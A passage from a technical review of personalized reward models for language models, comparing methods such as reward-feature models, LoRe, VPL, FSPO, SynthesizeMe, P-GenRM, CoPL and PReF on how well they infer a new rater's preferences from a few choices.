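μ is the weighted average of the feature differences and s² is their weighted variance. If two features with equal weight favor A by 3 and B by 1, then μ = 1 and s² = 4, and A's chance is 65% instead of 73%. This correction can't change which answer the model predicts, so it can improve accuracy only through its effect on training. It also treats a rater who is known to value both features equally just like a rater about whom the model knows too little to choose between them.

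**Sparse mixture of experts.** Wang and colleagues start with a score of the form

r(x, y) = π₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x)·r_K(x, y)

Each r_k is a small scoring layer, called an expert, and a router network sets the weights π_k from the question. Training uses ordinary pooled choices without rater IDs. With this training alone, the experts became nearly interchangeable, and the router gave them almost equal weight on every question. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training loss. One rewards relying on few experts for each question, another rewards using all the experts about equally overall, and the third penalizes experts whose scores rise and fall together. The method was tested on Reddit questions from four broad subject areas. With these terms, among the questions on which an expert had the most weight, the share from a single area rose from 61% to 85%. To fit a new rater,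 the method freezes the experts and adjusts only the router.

### Five hundred simulated newcomers

Barreto and colleagues tested their model with simulated raters on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 answer pairs. They defined 13 features that a computer can calculate exactly, such as an answer's length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the question. Each rater likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 8,192 different raters. The rater picks the answer with the higher total across the features. In the main setting, a rater has a 70% chance of liking each feature.

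The model learned its own 32 features from the choices of 60 training raters, without being given the 13 features. It was then tested on 500 other raters. Each training rater supplied about 3,200 choices during training, far more than any PRISM participant could.

| Adaptation examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy for new raters (%)** | 54.8 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 79.0 |

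A pooled model got 62.6% without any examples from the new rater, which was better than the personalized model did with five or fewer. Starting from average weights and moving away from them slowly might avoid much of this early shortfall. Accuracy hardly rose between 50 and 90 examples. These raters were perfectly consistent, so 100% accuracy was possible, and most of the remaining errors probably came from imperfect features, which more choices from the new rater can't correct.

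To test whether rater IDs matter in training, Barreto and colleagues also froze the pooled model's internal features and fitted separate weights to each new rater. With ten examples, this reached 62.9%, practically the same as the pooled model. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture how people differ. That seems likely, since training a pooled model does little to preserve differences that it averages away. But the comparison is partly confounded, because this version had to fit 1,024 weights from ten choices and the reward-feature model only 32. Models that retrained a small neural network for new raters did even worse, at 55.4% and 52.4%.

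Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, received ten of the rater's choices in their instructions and performed at chance. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the examples and applied a general standard of answer quality, which depends little on the number of adverbs. A follow-up test supports this explanation. For a simulated rater who always prefers the more helpful answer, Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, so it did better than chance, but the examples did not improve its accuracy.

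The instructions may partly explain the poor result. They called for an impartial judge who would be as objective as possible, and presented the earlier choices as help in understanding the task, without stating that one person with unusual tastes had made them all. Both models also date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the result is not a good guide to what a language model can now infer from ten choices.

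In other experiments that varied the rater population, the reward-feature model improved as the number of training raters rose from 20 to 100. With 32 or more features, its accuracy hardly depended on how much the raters disagreed, while the pooled model did much worse when disagreement was high. When the training raters came from a different population than the new ones, both models lost accuracy, but the pooled model lost far more. A personalized model can partly correct for such a mismatch because the new rater's own choices set the weights.

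The personalized model was also better at choosing answers. Barreto and colleagues generated 40 new answers to each test question with two larger Gemma models and had each reward model select the one it scored highest. The simulated raters preferred the personalized model's selection more often than the pooled model's, and the gap widened with more candidate answers.

### PersonalLLM and a conflicting rerun

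Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on 1,000 of PersonalLLM's simulated raters, with 45 choices from each, and tested it on another 1,000 who supplied nine choices each. The table gives accuracy for the new raters in percent.

| How much raters differ | Pooled model | LoRe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very diverse** | 86.4 | 93.3 | 6.9 |
| **Moderately diverse** | 87.2 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| **Nearly uniform** | 93.1 | 96.1 | 3.0 |

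The gain is largest where raters differ most, as theory predicts. But the "very diverse" raters are the ones whose preferences each nearly match a single reward model, so LoRe mainly needs to identify which of ten types a new rater belongs to. Nine choices between a rater's favorite and least favorite answers provide more than enough information for that.

Lee and colleagues later reran the very diverse setting with a different underlying language model, and the gain disappeared.

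| Method | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled model** | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| **PAL** | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| **LoRe** | 93.3 | 88.6 |
| **PReF** | not tested | 81.1 |
| **VRF** | not tested | 95.1 |

In the rerun, every personalized method except Lee and colleagues' own did worse than the pooled model, possibly because Bose and colleagues trained only one layer of their pooled model, while Lee and colleagues retrained an entire small network of 0.6 billion parameters. Training more of the pooled model leaves less for personalization to add. Each group also had more reason to tune its own method carefully than its rivals'. Until a third group compares the methods, LoRe's seven-point gain is better seen as a result for one setup than as a general property of the method.

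In the rerun, PReF was right 94.4% of the time for raters in the training data and 81.1% for new ones. Both groups come from the same simulated population, so PReF's features must have been able to represent the new raters' tastes fairly well. The drop came from estimating their weights from a few choices. VRF's accuracy fell only half a percentage point between the two groups, which suggests that its encoder and shared reference distributions help with this step.

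Barreto and colleagues' main test has the same weakness as PersonalLLM because its raters' tastes are weighted sums, the form that the models assume. A further test avoids part of this problem by using existing reward models as the raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, and leaving out one at a time to serve as the newcomer. The omitted model's preferences need not be a weighted sum of features learned from the others. With 50 adaptation examples, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases. The researchers had first removed all pairs on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, so the test measures how much personalization helps where opinion is divided, not on typical questions.

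### Personalization without rater IDs

Wang and colleagues' results complicate the finding that features learned from pooled data are useless for personalization. They tested their experts on RPR, a dataset in which the better answer depends on which attribute the reader wants, such as creativity or scientific rigor. Each of seven attributes served as a new rater, with 50 examples for adaptation.

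The sparse model's accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the same architecture without the three extra loss terms rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. Five examples were enough for a gain of about 14 points. So pooled data can yield features useful for personalization if training pushes the features apart. An ordinary pooled model isn't trained to do this, which may be why Barreto and colleagues gained nothing from its features.

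The gain was large in large part because accuracy started low. Before adaptation, the sparse model was right only 46.3% of the time because its general preferences often conflicted with the target attribute. Accuracy rose from about 30% to 81% on humor and entertainment, but only from 75% to 83% on scientific rigor, where the general preferences already matched the target. Few people's tastes are so consistently opposed to general opinion. On PersonalLLM's simulated raters, the gain was only 2.5 points, although the two other mixtures of experts that Wang and colleagues tried lost a little accuracy there.

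### Tastes that no training rater had

A factorized model can fit a new rater only if its features can express that person's taste. Suppose every training rater values detail and friendliness equally, so all their weights are multiples of (1, 1). Their choices depend only on the sum of the two qualities, and the model can fit all their choices with a single feature that measures the sum. Now suppose a new rater likes detail and dislikes friendliness. In the earlier example, answer A was one point ahead on detail and one point behind on friendliness, so the two answers tie on the sum. With only that feature, the model will give A a 50% chance of being chosen, however many choices the new rater makes.

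This could happen even if every rater in the training data cared about both qualities, as long as the two interests always went together. Hiring more raters like the first ones wouldn't help, but hiring a few who value the two qualities differently would.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this intuition into a theorem. Kang wanted to explain why personalized models beat pooled ones in some studies but not in others. In the theorem's online setting, users arrive one at a time with questions. The assistant offers each user several answers, the user picks one, and the model refits its features and weights. Kang measures success by regret, the total amount by which the model's top-ranked answers fall short of the users' true favorites.

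The condition requires the users' weights, taken together, to cover every direction in the feature space that can change which answer is best. Kang formalizes this by comparing the true features with each rival set that has nearly the right weights but would still lead to noticeably worse recommendations. If g is the difference between the rival and true features, the average of (w_h · g)² over users, questions and answers must stay above some positive minimum. Any feature error that would worsen recommendations noticeably must therefore also change some users' scores, so that it can be detected from their choices.

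Kang proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the fastest possible learning. When it holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs, even for a simple algorithm that always acts on its current best estimate. With a fixed dataset, the number of examples needed to bring the error below ε grows only with log(1/ε). When the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for every algorithm in a broad class. Logarithmic growth is slow, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million, but regret keeps increasing for as long as the process runs.

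The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of shared features, that each user's favorite answer beats the rest by a clear margin, and that the set of users is finite. The last assumption matters most for a cold start. Regret is measured only for users in that set, so the condition leaves out any direction that doesn't affect the best answer for any of them, even though a new user may care about that direction. For new raters, the theorem is therefore more useful for showing the risk of a uniform training group than for guaranteeing that a diverse one will work.

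Chen and colleagues do give a guarantee for new raters, in a simplified version of PAL that transforms the text representations linearly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra loss for a new rater is at most

√((D² + D·K²)/N) + √(K/m)

D is the length of the numerical representation of the text, K the number of prototypes, N the number of training raters and m the number of choices from each rater. The first term is the error from imperfect shared parts, and only more training raters reduce it. The second is the error from estimating a newcomer's weights, and it shrinks with more choices. With D = 1,000 and K = 5, N has to exceed a million before the first term falls below 1, so the formula shows how the error depends on these quantities but isn't useful for planning a dataset. It also measures error relative to the best possible set of prototypes of the same kind, so it leaves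 out the error from tastes that no such set could express.

### Tastes that depend on the question

A rater may want short answers about code and long ones about history. A model with one feature for length would need a negative weight for code and a positive weight for history, but each rater has only one weight per feature. If the rater has made equal numbers of choices on both subjects, the best compromise is close to zero, so length barely affects the model's predictions for this rater, even though it matters to them on both subjects.

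Because the features take the question as input, a model can in principle learn separate features for the length of code answers and the length of history answers. But each additional subject then adds another weight to estimate, and a rater's choices about code don't help estimate the weight for history. A single feature that rewards brevity on code and length on history needs only one weight. PAL-B's prototypes and the router in the mixture of experts are designed to capture such patterns, but a model can learn this one only if enough training raters share it. A rater who prefers long code answers and short history answers needs a negative weight on that feature, which the reward-feature model and PReF allow. LoRe and PAL don't allow negative weights, so they can represent that rater only if they have also learned the opposite pattern.

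## Inferring a new rater's preferences from a few examples

Logistic regression finds the weights that best explain a new rater's choices, using little or no information about which weights are common. In Lee and colleagues' rerun of PersonalLLM, this step lowered PReF's accuracy by 13 points. Other methods train a model on many raters to infer preferences from a few choices, comparing its predictions with each rater's later choices so it learns what the first few usually imply about the rest.

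A few choices can't identify a person without such background knowledge. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FSPO* that N choices, each between two answers, can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of rater, which is 16 for four choices and 256 for eight. The real number is lower because raters are inconsistent and most choose the same way on many pairs.

### Encoders: VPL and GPO

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues proposed in 2024, compresses a rater's choices into a short list of numbers called a latent code. An encoder network reads the pairs and the rater's choices, and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code z. The reward model then scores an answer from the text and z together. Both networks train at the same time on

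loss = prediction loss given z + β · KL(rater's code ‖ standard code)

The KL divergence penalty measures how far the rater's code is from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without this penalty, the encoder could give each training rater an arbitrary code and have no sensible code for a new rater. After training, the encoder needs only one pass to produce a new rater's code.

A common complaint about this kind of encoder is that its code stays close to the standard one, however many examples the rater supplies. This general problem is called posterior collapse, and the penalty is its main cause. Suppose one number in the code could separate two equally large groups of raters, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With β = 1, the penalty for either code is ½(1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) = 0.82. If the groups disagree about a pair and the model can't distinguish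 them, its loss on that pair is ln 2, or 0.69, so identifying the group reduces the loss by at most 0.69 per disputed pair. When a rater's data contain only one disputed pair, giving everyone the standard code produces a lower total loss. The problem can also sustain itself. If the reward model doesn't use z early in training, changing z doesn't improve its predictions, so only the penalty acts on the encoder.

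*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how well VPL infers a rater's preferences from a few examples. It tested VPL on 10,000 simulated raters, half of whom valued helpfulness most and half honesty, with eight choices from each. VPL was right on 72.7% of pairs where the two groups agreed and 50.3% of pairs where they disagreed. A pooled model got 74.5% and 49.9%, so VPL had learned almost nothing about which group a rater belonged to, even for raters in its training data. In a version with four groups, a plot of VPL's codes for the raters showed no clear clusters by group, which suggests that the codes themselves were uninformative.

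Neither result shows how one rater's code changes as examples accumulate. On real unseen raters, Cai and colleagues found that VPL's accuracy rose with more examples. Collapse therefore looks like a risk when few of a rater's pairs are disputed, rather than an inevitable result of the design.

VPL also has to compute its code before the next question is available. Group preference optimization (GPO), which Zhao, Dang and Grover introduced in 2023, avoids this. A language model turns each earlier question and answer into a list of numbers. A separate small transformer, the type of network that language models are built on, takes those lists and the rater's verdicts as input and predicts the verdict on a new answer. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to the earlier choices most relevant to the new answer.

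A simplified example shows why this could help with tastes that depend on the question. A rater has picked the shorter answer once, on a question about code (−1), and the longer answer twice, on questions about history (+1 each). The plain average of these choices is +0.33, which favors long answers on every question. For a new code question, the three choices have relevance scores of 2, 0 and 0. Attention converts these scores into weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the weighted average is −0.57, which correctly favors a short answer.

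The transformer has to learn from many raters what makes one choice relevant to another, and it can only use distinctions that the language model's numbers already capture. Singh and colleagues add that GPO was tested on multiple-choice survey questions, which are much more structured than a choice between two long answers. Later researchers have used GPO as one of their comparison methods on choices of that kind.

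### Examples in the prompt: FSPO

A language model can read the rater's choices as text in its prompt. When Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices each, the models did no better than chance, but neither had been trained for the task. Singh and colleagues use few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) to train a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model for this task.

Each training step takes one rater, places four or eight of their choices in the prompt, and adds a question that the rater has also judged. Training raises the probability of the answer the rater preferred relative to the one they rejected. The model's score for an answer y is

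r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model would write y after reading the examples and the question, and π_ref(y) is the same probability before this stage of training. The loss pulls the difference between the two answers' scores towards ½, so the difference can't grow without limit. The same model can score answers as a reward model or write them as an assistant.

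This training requires many raters with many choices each, which Singh and colleagues generated. For their general question-answering task, they had language models write 1,500 personas, starting from combinations of age, region and gender. To get answers that differed in substance, they asked for several viewpoints on each question and then for an answer from each viewpoint. A language model chose between answers on each persona's behalf, judging every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs where the order changed the choice.

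Short personas often left the choice open. For example, a description that doesn't mention food doesn't show whether the person would prefer a vegan recipe or a steakhouse. In those cases the pipeline picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the persona justifying it, so that later choices would be consistent. This reduced the uncertainty of the simulated verdicts from 0.64 to 0.13, where a coin flip is 0.69, though real raters are unlikely to be that consistent.

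In simulation, GPT-4o judged the answers using the persona's full description. The table shows how often it chose FSPO's answer over one from the original Llama model, for personas and questions not used in training.

| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FSPO's win rate (%)** | 65.7 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 82.6 |

A model trained on the same kind of preferences without personalization won 72.4% of the time. FSPO therefore needed more than four examples before personalization helped. A variant that writes a description of the rater before answering raised the win rate to 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.9% for a model given the true persona.

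Singh and colleagues then tested the model on 50 people recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific and divided evenly by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and those choices became the examples in the prompt. Participants then chose between a personalized answer and a baseline answer to each of eleven new questions. The researchers randomized the order, removed formatting, and made sure both answers offered the same number of viewpoints. They also set the original Llama's target length at about 250 words, FSPO's average.

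Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original Llama's 68.2% of the time (± 1.9). Against a model fine-tuned to imitate answers from the same synthetic data, FSPO won 72.3% of the time (± 1.3). If FSPO had no advantage, the probability of such a result would be about six in a billion under a binomial test, although that test assumes independent choices and each person made several.

These results show that training on simulated raters can produce answers that real people like better, but not how much of the advantage comes from personalization. In simulation, the unpersonalized preference-trained model already beat the original Llama 72.4% of the time, and the human study didn't include that model. A direct test would be to give FSPO another participant's nine choices and see whether people liked the answers less. The questions were also about topics where people's circumstances matter,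 such as what to do at the weekend. Singh and colleagues left out political and moral questions, partly to avoid reinforcing people's biases.

### Written descriptions: SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM

A description in words has one clear advantage over a latent code, which is that the rater can read it and object. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, produce one from about five to fifteen of a rater's pairs, without training a model on that person. They set some of the pairs aside for checking and proceed in three steps:

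1. A language model guesses which answer the rater picked in each remaining pair and explains why. The method discards the wrong guesses. It tries ten random selections of pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the choices set aside.
2. The model writes a persona from those explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method repeats the first step to find the most useful example choices.

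The persona and the examples go into the prompt of a judge model, a language model that writes an evaluation of the answers before giving a verdict. Ryan and colleagues also improved the instructions for writing personas by running an automatic optimizer on other raters' data.

The second and third steps depend on explanations that the method has checked against very few choices. If it sets aside three choices for the check, an explanation with no predictive value has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. Across ten independent attempts with such explanations, there is a 74% chance that at least one does. The check can filter out bad explanations on average, but it can't establish that the surviving one is true of a particular person.

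Ryan and colleagues compared the personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI system. They used GPT-4o mini to judge whether a persona and a statement were a strong match. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 56.1% of personas matched the right participant's statement, and 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen participant's. The difference is statistically significant but small. Most of the matches therefore came from descriptions that would fit many people, such as a liking for clear and accurate answers.

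The example choices seem to matter more than the persona. On data from Chatbot Arena, the 70-billion-parameter judge was right 62.0% of the time with examples, whether or not it also had a persona. With only the persona, it was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for an unpersonalized judge, though the margins of error are about four points. Accuracy on the same source rose by about 0.8 points for each example pair added between two and fifteen.

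A single persona also can't easily describe a rater whose tastes change with the subject. P-GenRM, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, writes a new persona suited to each question, along with a list of weighted criteria and a score for each answer. It bases these on three of the rater's earlier choices and any preferences the rater has stated.

In a published example, one PRISM participant asks for music recommendations and also asks whether people are responsible for their immoral actions. Helpfulness gets 30 of 100 points for both questions. Creativity gets 10 points for the music question, while the moral question has no separate creativity criterion and gives 15 points to philosophical engagement. According to the analysis for the moral question, the participant cares more about values on ethical topics, but the values criterion gets 5 points there and 10 for music. Readable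 criteria let people see such contradictions but don't prevent them.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, keeping those that led to the right choice. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 0.5 × coverage of the rater's stated preferences + 1.0 × correct choice

Another language model scored the coverage from 0 to 1. Finally, they gradually increased the share of difficult pairs and rewarded only correct choices.

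At test time, P-GenRM can also use the choices of similar raters. It sorts known raters' preference descriptions into 50 clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the new rater, and selects the most similar raters in it as neighbors. It evaluates the answers several times using the new rater's choices and once using each neighbor's, then adds the two averages. The neighbors as a group therefore count as much as the new rater, however many there are. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for the 8-billion-parameter version.

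| Evaluations combined | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| **1 from the rater's choices** | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| **16 from the rater's choices** | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| **32 from the rater's choices** | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| **16 from the rater's, 8 from neighbors'** | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| **16 from the rater's, 16 from neighbors'** | 72.6 | 64.6 |
| **8 from neighbors' only** | 66.9 | 57.7 |

Adding eight neighbors helps about as much as sixteen more evaluations based on the rater's own choices, so neighbors mainly save computation. Using sixteen neighbors removes the entire gain, perhaps because the additional ones are less similar. Neighbors alone are a poor substitute for the rater. They also don't help with a rater who has no history, because the method needs the rater's choices to find the right cluster.

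Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the Arena data of 59.8% with one earlier choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. They attribute the jump to three being the smallest number that can reveal a consistent pattern. The eight-point increase is still surprisingly large for one more choice, and it comes at the number of examples they adopted for the method, so other datasets may show a different threshold.

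Another test of P-GenRM used personal questions from StackExchange, again with three past interactions per user. The reward models ranked six language models by the quality of their answers, and other language models supplied the reference ranking. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a far larger general-purpose model. With six items to rank, the smallest possible change in this correlation is 0.057, which is the gap between the two models in each of the three subject areas. P-GenRM scored higher in two areas and lower in one, so this is weak evidence that it generalizes better.

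### Borrowing from neighbors: CoPL

CoPL (collaborative preference learning) makes neighbors the core of its method. It builds a graph with one type of link between each known rater and the answers they preferred, and another type between the rater and the answers they rejected. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each rater's vector from the vectors of the linked answers, and each answer's vector from those of the linked raters. Two raters who never judged the same pair can end up with similar vectors because a chain of other raters connects them.

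A language model then uses the rater's vector to score new text. The model contains several small sets of adjustable parameters, called experts, and the vector determines which expert it uses alongside a shared one.

A new rater has no vector, so CoPL looks for known raters who preferred at least one of the same answers. It weights each of these neighbors by how well their predicted preferences match the new rater's choices, then takes the weighted average of their vectors. Suppose a new rater has made three choices, and the model gives neighbor A probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 of making the same choices, and neighbor B probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying each neighbor's probabilities gives 0.504 for A and 0.060 for B, so with the simplest setting A gets 89% of the weight and B gets 11%. Bayes' rule would give the same weights if the new rater were certain to share one neighbor's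 tastes and both neighbors were equally likely beforehand.

Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 100 new simulated raters, each with sixteen choices, from four groups. With a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, CoPL was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a pooled model. An unweighted average of the neighbors' vectors gave 59.9%, and fitting a new vector to the rater's choices by gradient descent gave 59.2%. In this setting, comparing new raters with known ones worked better than fitting a vector from scratch, and it required no training for each new rater.

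The simulation suited the method because it had only four kinds of rater, so a newcomer was almost certain to have neighbors with identical tastes. All the raters also chose from the same 25,993 pairs, with an average of about six known raters per pair. PRISM participants wrote their own questions, so a newcomer there would usually have no neighbors. A developer could avoid this problem by having every new rater judge pairs from an existing pool.

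### A learned starting point: Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling keeps the weighted sum of reward features and the gradient step on a new rater's weights, but learns the starting weights. It uses MAML, treating each rater as a separate learning problem. Cai and colleagues put 10% of each training rater's choices in the support set and 90% in the query set. The inner loop takes one gradient step on the rater's weights alone, and the outer loop updates the shared starting weights and the features.

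In the outer loop, raters who remain hard to predict after adaptation count for more. The method multiplies each rater's loss on the query set, L, by

sigmoid( (L − τ) / γ )

where τ is a threshold, normally the median loss in the current batch, and γ = 0.5 controls how sharply the weighting changes. If two raters have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.60. The harder rater's loss therefore gets about one and a half times the weight of the easier rater's.

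A rater can be hard to predict because their tastes are unusual or because they choose inconsistently, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two. As the formula is written, L is a sum over the rater's choices, so raters who made more choices would appear harder to predict. When Cai and colleagues concentrated on the hardest tenth of raters, overall accuracy fell and accuracy for those raters didn't improve.

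They removed each component in turn and measured accuracy on PRISM's unseen raters, averaging over 20 random splits of the participants. The last column covers the 10% of raters for whom each version did worst.

| Version | All unseen raters (%) | Worst tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 64.9 | 37.9 |
| **Without meta-learning** | 63.1 | 36.1 |
| **Without extra weight on hard raters** | 64.5 | 37.2 |
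| **One network instead of weighted features** | 63.8 | 37.2 |

Meta-learning makes the largest difference, raising accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. But a pooled model reached 64.2% in the same experiments, and personalization without meta-learning did worse than that. The learned starting point mostly offsets the harm from fitting weights to very few choices, leaving a gain of 0.7 points over the pooled model. Giving extra weight to hard raters adds 0.4 points overall and 0.7 for the worst tenth of raters, both within the variation between runs. Accuracy below 50% for the worst tenth is less alarming than it looks, because with so few test choices per person, accuracy will be low for some raters by chance.

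The method personalizes very little. Cai and colleagues used two features and found no noticeable benefit from adding more. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer wins, so the only difference between raters that can affect accuracy is how they balance the two features. The adjustment is also small. On PRISM the learning rate is 0.001, and the first step of Adam, the optimizer they used, moves each weight by about that amount regardless of the gradient's size. Unless the features take very large values, a step that small would change the winner only when two answers have nearly equal scores.

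Much of the gain could therefore come from better shared features rather than from adapting to each rater. But adaptation evidently has some effect, because accuracy on unseen raters rose as they supplied more examples. Reporting the accuracy of the starting weights before adaptation would show how large that effect is.

### Examples, computation and the first question

The methods differ most in which stage requires the most work. The table lists the number of examples used in each method's main tests, except for VPL and GPO, whose numbers come from later researchers' tests.

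| Method | Examples per new rater | Computation for a new rater | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VPL** | 8 or 16 | One pass through an encoder | Can use the standard code |
| **GPO** | About 3 PRISM conversations, or 50 TL;DR choices | A small transformer rereads the choices for each prediction | Has nothing to attend to |
| **FSPO** | 8 in simulation, 9 with people | A longer prompt for every answer | Gets a prompt unlike those in training |
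| **SynthesizeMe** | About 5 to 15 | Many judge calls once, then a longer prompt | Reduces to an ordinary judge |
| **P-GenRM** | 3 | One to 24 written evaluations per question | Has only the rater's stated wishes, if any |
| **CoPL** | 8 or 16 | One weighted average | Has no neighbors to average |
| **Meta Reward Modeling** | About 3 PRISM conversations, or 50 TL;DR choices | One gradient step on two weights | Can use the starting weights |

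With ten pairs from a rater, SynthesizeMe could make up to about 200 calls to a language model, since each of its twenty trials may process all ten. That is manageable when done once per person. P-GenRM repeats its extra computation for every question, which matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score an enormous number of answers. On eight graphics processors, its Arena test took 14 minutes with one evaluation per pair and 23 minutes with 24 evaluations per pair. The increase is modest because the evaluations run in parallel, and those based on the same rater's choices share the work of reading the prompt. VPL, CoPL and Meta Reward Modeling store a few numbers per rater and add almost no computation to scoring.

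None of these methods can personalize before a rater's first choice, and a pooled model may remain better for several choices after that. In simulation, FSPO needed more than four examples to beat its unpersonalized counterpart. On the Arena data, P-GenRM with one or two examples was less accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned reward model of the same size, which reached 67.2%. With five examples, Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model did worse than a pooled model, but by ten it did better. A developer could start every new rater on the pooled model and switch once the personalized one predicts that person's choices better, although it would be hard to tell when that happens from so few choices.

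The number of examples is also only a rough guide to how much a method can learn about a new rater. If nearly everyone prefers the same answer in each of a newcomer's eight pairs, the choices reveal almost nothing about that person's own preferences, and no encoder, prompt or set of neighbors can recover the missing information.

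## Choosing which questions to ask a new rater

A developer who chooses which pairs a new rater judges can skip those that everyone judges the same way. Suppose the rater is equally likely to share the tastes of Lena, who likes long answers, or Sam, who likes short ones.

| Pair | Lena picks A | Sam picks A | Chance of Lena's tastes if the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is correct, B has an obvious mistake** | 95% | 95% | 50% |
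| **A is long, B is short** | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| **A and B are almost identical** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For the long and short answers, it is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The pair with the obvious mistake does not change the developer's estimate, whichever answer the rater picks.

Expected information gain measures how useful a question is. It is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the current belief minus the average entropy after the answer. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit and an 80/20 belief has 0.72 bits, so the pair that differs in length has an expected gain of 0.28 bits and the other two pairs have none. A useful question is one that plausible raters would answer differently. The pair of almost identical answers doesn't meet this condition, but a careless developer could still choose it because its outcome is as hard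 to predict as possible.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives the equivalent rule for models with reward features. A comparison is informative when the two answers' features differ a lot and the outcome isn't close to certain. In logistic regression, for a given feature difference, the information from a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks the first answer. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so the near-certain choice gives about a fifth as much information as the even one.

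### PReF's procedure

PReF, which learns its reward features from many raters' choices, fits a new rater's weights in a loop:

1. Ask about a random pair.
2. Estimate the rater's weights from all the choices so far, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
3. Calculate a confidence region, the range of weights that is still plausible given those choices.
4. Find the pair whose score difference varies most across that region.
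5. Ask the rater about it and go back to step 2.

Shenfeld and colleagues define the uncertainty of a candidate pair as the largest error the current estimate could be making about it:

U(Δ) = max |w·Δ − ŵ·Δ| over all w in C, which works out as ζ · √(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ)

H = Σ p_s(1 − p_s) Δ_s Δ_sᵀ + βI

- **Δ** is the difference between the two answers' features.
- **ŵ** is the current estimate of the rater's weights, **C** is the confidence region around it, and **w** is any set of weights inside C.
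- **H** is a matrix that records how much the earlier choices have revealed about each combination of features. For the s-th pair the rater judged, **Δ_s** is the feature difference and **p_s** is the probability of picking A under the current estimate.
- **β** is the strength of the penalty, and **I** is the identity matrix.
- **ζ** sets the size of the region for a chosen level of confidence. It is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pair comes out on top.

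In the earlier example with detail and friendliness, the rater first chose between two answers with Δ = (1, −1). Before that choice, with β = 1, the square root was 1.41 both for this pair and for one with Δ = (1, 1). Afterwards it fell to 1.18 for (1, −1) but stayed at 1.41 for (1, 1), because the choice gave no information about that combination. PReF would therefore next select a pair in which one answer scores higher on both features.

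The formula measures uncertainty about the score difference, which can be high even when the choice is nearly certain. If the difference is between −1 and 1, the chance that the rater chooses A is between 27% and 73%. If it is between 4 and 6, the formula treats it as equally uncertain, but the rater will almost certainly choose A. This matters less than it might, because the penalty keeps the estimate at zero for combinations that no question has tested, which makes the predicted chance 50%.

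PReF can also create new answer pairs instead of picking from a fixed list. Shenfeld and colleagues calculate which difference in features would be most informative, then steer a language model to write two answers that differ in that way.

### PReF's results

Most of the evidence comes from simulated raters. For one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 raters, each with two traits, such as liking concise answers or formal ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a language-model judge preferred the personalized answers to the original model's.

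| Choices from the new rater | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PReF** | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| **VPL** | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| **PAL** | 56 | 59 | 61 |

PReF gained six points from choices six through ten and only two from the next ten. After five choices, its reward model also ranked answers better than a pooled model. In a separate simulation, 15 chosen questions did as well as more than 40 random ones.

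The human test used features learned from the same simulated raters. Shenfeld and colleagues report recruiting 28 volunteers, though their breakdown of results covers 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and engineering. Each person saw 30 prompts with two answers and picked one or neither. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used them to learn the person's weights. The other 15 were the test, and participants didn't know anything had changed.

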